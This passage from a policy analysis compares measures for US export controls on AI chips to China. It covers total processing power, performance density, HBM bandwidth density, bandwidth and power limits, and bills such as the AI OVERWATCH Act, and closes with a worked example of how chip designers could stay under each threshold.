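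A maker can get under both limits by splitting a larger chip, such as a B300, into three, but the sales conditions would still restrict its exports. An exporter must show that the total TPP it ships to China and Macau is at most half of what it has shipped to US customers in the same product. A chip cut down only for China has no US sales, so its allowance is zero. Because the allowance caps total TPP, dividing it among smaller chips doesn't increase the TPP a buyer can get.

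(The rule's summary adds that the chip must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, which would exclude every later product. The list of certifications in the regulation itself doesn't repeat this condition, so a new chip with enough US sales might qualify.)

The January measures are also much easier to check than density. Before export, an independent US laboratory with no financial stake in the sale must test a sample from each shipment and confirm its TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its connections to other devices). The laboratory doesn't need to know the die area to do this.

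To prevent relabelling, BIS counts any traffic between the chip and DRAM (ordinary working memory) as memory bandwidth unless the exporter has already counted it as interconnect bandwidth. Exporters have to report interconnect bandwidth, but the rule doesn't limit it. A designer who needs to get below the performance limit of 21,000 can therefore cut arithmetic performance and keep the fastest available links between chips, as Nvidia did with the H20.

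### The control on high-bandwidth memory

BIS has applied a different kind of density to memory since December 2024. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the agency justified controlling HBM by its importance to advanced AI models and supercomputing. The test is:

memory bandwidth density = memory bandwidth ÷ area of the package or stack

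High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold separately is controlled if its bandwidth exceeds 2 GB/s per mm². An H200 has six HBM stacks that together deliver 4800 GB/s, or 800 GB/s each. Each stack covers roughly 100 mm², so its bandwidth density is about 8 GB/s per mm², four times the limit.

The denominator differs from applicable die area in three ways. First, it is the part's footprint, whereas for applicable die area BIS adds up every level of a stack of logic dies. Adding up the levels of a stack with eight memory dies and a base die would give about 900 mm² of silicon, and dividing 800 GB/s by that would give only 0.9, below the limit. Second, the footprint doesn't depend on the type of transistor, so nobody has to determine whether a die is planar. Third, anyone who has the part can measure its footprint with callipers, without opening it or asking the designer.

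The area of packaged memory can be hard to find, and Del Sozzo and colleagues left HBM out of most of their analysis because they had no published figures for it. They write that the older HBM2 standard generally seems to be exportable while newer versions are not. The V100's HBM2 stacks deliver about 225 GB/s each, which for a 100 mm² package would give 2.25 GB/s per mm², slightly over the limit. Their view that HBM2 is exportable therefore probably depends on a somewhat larger package or on a licence exception.

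A memory maker can't avoid the control by splitting a stack into smaller ones, because half the connections on half the area give the same density. The control also has no minimum like the TPP of 1600, so it applies to parts of any size.

A maker could avoid this control by padding the package. Putting an 800 GB/s stack in a 400 mm² package would bring it down to the limit of 2 GB/s per mm², and packaging material costs far less than blank silicon. But the larger package would be awkward to use, since HBM has to sit very close to the processor. A seller can also avoid the control by attaching the memory to a processor, because the product is then classified by TPP and performance density instead.

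Package area would be a poor denominator for logic chips because a designer could lower any chip's performance density by ordering a bigger package. It would, however, end the arguments about cache and input/output dies.

### Limits on memory and interconnect bandwidth

The most developed proposal is to keep density and add bandwidth limits for each chip. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), a bill on chip exports to China and several other countries, would control a data-centre chip that reaches any one of these:

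- 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth
- 1,100 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth
- 1,700 GB/s for the two added together

Lowering one figure, which was enough for the A800, therefore isn't enough to escape the controls. The combined limit stops designers from escaping them by keeping a chip just below both of the other limits.

A limit of 1,400 GB/s on memory bandwidth, and of 1,700 GB/s on memory and link bandwidth combined, would control the H20, which the density test misses. The H20 has 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The L20, with 864 GB/s, and the V100, with 900 GB/s, would remain uncontrolled. If Nvidia kept the H20's 900 GB/s links, it would have to cut memory bandwidth below 800 GB/s to meet the combined limit. If it cut most of the link bandwidth, memory bandwidth would still have to stay below 1,400 GB/s, and a 70 GB model would take at least 50 milliseconds to generate each token, up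 from 17.5.

Bandwidth is easy to measure, since anyone with the chip can time how long it takes to move a known amount of data. It also distinguishes products that density can't, such as the two versions of Huawei's Ascend 950 that Epoch AI describes. (The proposed limit is too low to separate these two, as both exceed it.)

However, makers could avoid a bandwidth limit for each chip by splitting the chip into smaller ones, as they could with the original TPP limit. If a maker split an H20 evenly into three, each part would have about 1,333 GB/s of memory bandwidth and 300 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth. Both figures and their total, 1,633 GB/s, would be under their respective limits. Each part would also have a TPP of 789, too low for the density test to apply.

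The proposed limits count only DRAM, so a designer could also use a large cache to reduce DRAM traffic, though this would mainly help with small models.

Ning and Wentzlaff provide the best research support for this approach. Their simulations favour adding architectural limits to theoretical performance, which is different from replacing TPP with bandwidth. A chip with slow memory and very fast arithmetic could still be useful for training.

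### Performance per watt and per dollar

Like density, performance per watt stays the same when a maker splits a chip evenly. A limit of 12 TPP per watt, just below the A100's 12.5, would catch the A100, L4, H100 and B300 but not the V100 or the H20. The density limit of 5.92 divides these six chips the same way, so switching to performance per watt would still miss the H20 and catch the L4.

Power is also harder to define than area. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that a chip's rated power is generally about two-thirds of the most it can draw. Its advertised speed assumes a clock rate that it can sustain only briefly. A maker could lower the score by stating a higher power rating, or by designing a chip that wastes electricity. Under the January 2026 rule, exporters report "peak power consumption at max TPP", which is more precise, but the laboratory doesn't have to confirm that figure.

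The density limit is meant to affect how much restricted buyers pay for computing, and performance per dollar tracks that more closely than density does. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300 offers 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20 and 2.57 times as much as the H200. The B300's density is about 12 times the H20's, so in this comparison density overstates the buyer's financial disadvantage by more than a factor of two.

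Price would be a very bad legal threshold, however. Nvidia usually publishes no official price for its leading chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to drop about a third of the GPUs from their cost analysis. A seller could also escape the limit by raising the list price and giving the buyer a discount on something else. The measure is more useful for judging whether the controls work than for classifying products.

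### Thresholds that move with the best chip

The US semiconductor industry has asked BIS to adjust its limits as technology changes. The simplest way would be to set each limit as a percentage of the best available chip's value. In 2023, the TPP limit of 4800 and the density limit of 5.92 were each about 30 percent of the H100's values. At 30 percent of the B300's values, the limits would be a TPP of about 17,000 and a density of about 10.7.

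The H200, with a TPP of 15,832, would then meet the TPP limit but fail the density limit. This is a good reason to keep a density test if the TPP limit rises, since a higher limit leaves room for larger pieces of a flagship chip. But the floor would have to move too. If it stayed at the same percentage of the TPP limit as in 2023, it would rise from 1600 to about 5,660, and a maker could avoid the controls on an H200 by splitting it into only three parts.

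An outsider could calculate these limits as easily as the present ones if BIS named the reference chip. But the companies subject to the limits would also determine them. For example, under a moving limit, the B300's faster 4-bit arithmetic alone would have raised the thresholds for every other chip by 56 percent.

BIS has instead changed its policy in one large step. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that allowing H200 sales leaves a 3.54-fold gap, the same as under the 2022 rule, which allowed the H800.

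### A lower TPP limit without a density test

The simplest replacement would be a TPP limit of 1600 for all data-centre chips. Nothing would change for chips with a density of 5.92 or more, because they already need a licence at a TPP of 1600 or above. The limit would newly apply to less dense chips such as the V100, the L20 and the H20, but the L2, with a TPP of 1544, would still not need a licence.

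A limit based only on each chip's performance could be checked from the data sheet alone. Designers could no longer avoid the controls by adding blank silicon or cache, and could do so only by lowering each chip's performance. Gaming chips could keep a separate exemption, as they have now.

The original objection, that such a limit would cover old data-centre products, is now much weaker, because the V100 is nine years old and the low-density chip that most worried officials was the H20. The stronger objection is that the limit doesn't take cost into account. Under the present rule, a buyer of uncontrolled chips with a TPP between 1600 and 2400 has to accept a density below 3.2, but under a plain TPP limit, permitted chips could have any density. The limit also wouldn't cover memory bandwidth, so a maker could sell a chip with a TPP of 1599 and memory as fast as the H20's.

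### What bills in Congress use

Legislators have mostly copied the density thresholds. The GAIN AI Act would give American companies access to advanced chips before buyers in countries such as China, according to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. Of the bill's several versions, the Senate Banking Committee's text and one from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) use the same three tests: a TPP of 4800, a TPP of 2400 with a density of 1.6, and a TPP of 1600 with a density of 3.2. Both also add a memory-bandwidth limit of 1,400 GB/s.

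One passage of the amendment printed in the Congressional Record (2025) that September doesn't mention density. It declares it US policy to deny licences for the most powerful chips, "including such chips with a total processing power of 4,800 or above". The passage states policy but doesn't define which chips the act would cover.

The House and Senate versions of the AI OVERWATCH Act also use the three tests, along with the bandwidth limits. They drop the 5.92 figure because they merge the two tiers, and the lower thresholds already include everything above it. The bills exclude all chips not designed or marketed for data centres, even those with a TPP above 4800, which BIS's own rules would continue to control. Both bills use 3A090's definition of density as of a fixed date, so BIS couldn't change the statutory formula by amending 3A090. Officials couldn't revise the parameters until 18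 months after Congress receives a required strategy in the House version, or 24 months in the Senate version.

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) goes further by creating a class of "restricted" chips. A chip is restricted if its TPP is at least 21,000, or if its TPP is at least 1600 and its density is at least 21. The H200's density of 19.4 is just below that threshold, and the B200's 22.5 is just above it. The bill would fill the gap in the January rule, because a third of a B300 has a TPP under 21,000 but a density of 35. For chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the thresholds are lower: a TPP of 4800, a TPP of 2400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1600 with a density of 3.2. Newer chips would therefore face stricter limits, the opposite of what happens under a limit that rises as the best chip improves.

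In June 2026, Representative Mast proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that still defines performance density by reference to 3A090 (House Rules Committee, 2026). An amendment from Representative Moylan would have officials assess Chinese AI chips by many properties, including bandwidth, power efficiency, die size and manufacturing cost (House Rules Committee, 2026). Representative Huizenga's amendment concerns ways to verify whether someone has diverted a chip (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Such verification would complement any of these measures.

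None of this is law yet. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December 2026 that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to attach AI OVERWATCH and two other export bills to the defence bill. The final text could differ from the versions introduced.

### One chip under each measure

Suppose a company has sold a data-centre chip in the United States since 2025. The chip has a TPP of 16,000, an 800 mm² die, six HBM stacks delivering 4800 GB/s, 900 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth and a 700-watt power rating, and it costs $30,000. In 2027, the company launches a second chip with one-sixth of each of these figures, including a TPP of about 2667 and a single HBM stack, so both chips have a performance density of 20.

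| Measure | Original chip | One-sixth chip | How a designer could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4800 alone | Controlled | Free | Split the original into four |
| TPP of 1600 with density of 5.92 | Controlled | Controlled | Add die area, or split into 11 |
| January 2026 limits | Eligible for review | Within the limits, but needs US sales | Lower TPP or memory bandwidth |
| HBM density above 2, for stacks sold separately | Controlled (8) | Controlled (8) | Use a larger package |
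| Proposed bandwidth limits | Controlled | Free (950 GB/s in total) | Split into four, or use more cache |
| 12 TPP per watt | Controlled (22.9) | Controlled (22.9) | Rate the original above 1,333 watts |
| TPP per dollar | 0.53 | 0.53 | Change the list price |
| 30 percent of the B300's TPP | Free | Free | No change needed |
| TPP of 1600 alone | Controlled | Controlled | Split into 11 |
| Senate bill's restricted class | Not restricted | Restricted | Keep the new chip's TPP below 1600 |

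The Senate bill treats the small chip more strictly than the original because the small chip is a new product. A maker who wants to sell to China would therefore gain nothing by splitting an existing chip, unless each part had a TPP below 1600. If the chip were split into 11 parts, each would have a TPP of about 1455 and total bandwidth of about 518 GB/s, and neither the density thresholds nor the proposed bandwidth limits would apply. Only a measure that adds up performance across many chips could cover them. BIS now uses such a measure, aggregate TPP, for data centres, but applies it only to chips that are already controlled.
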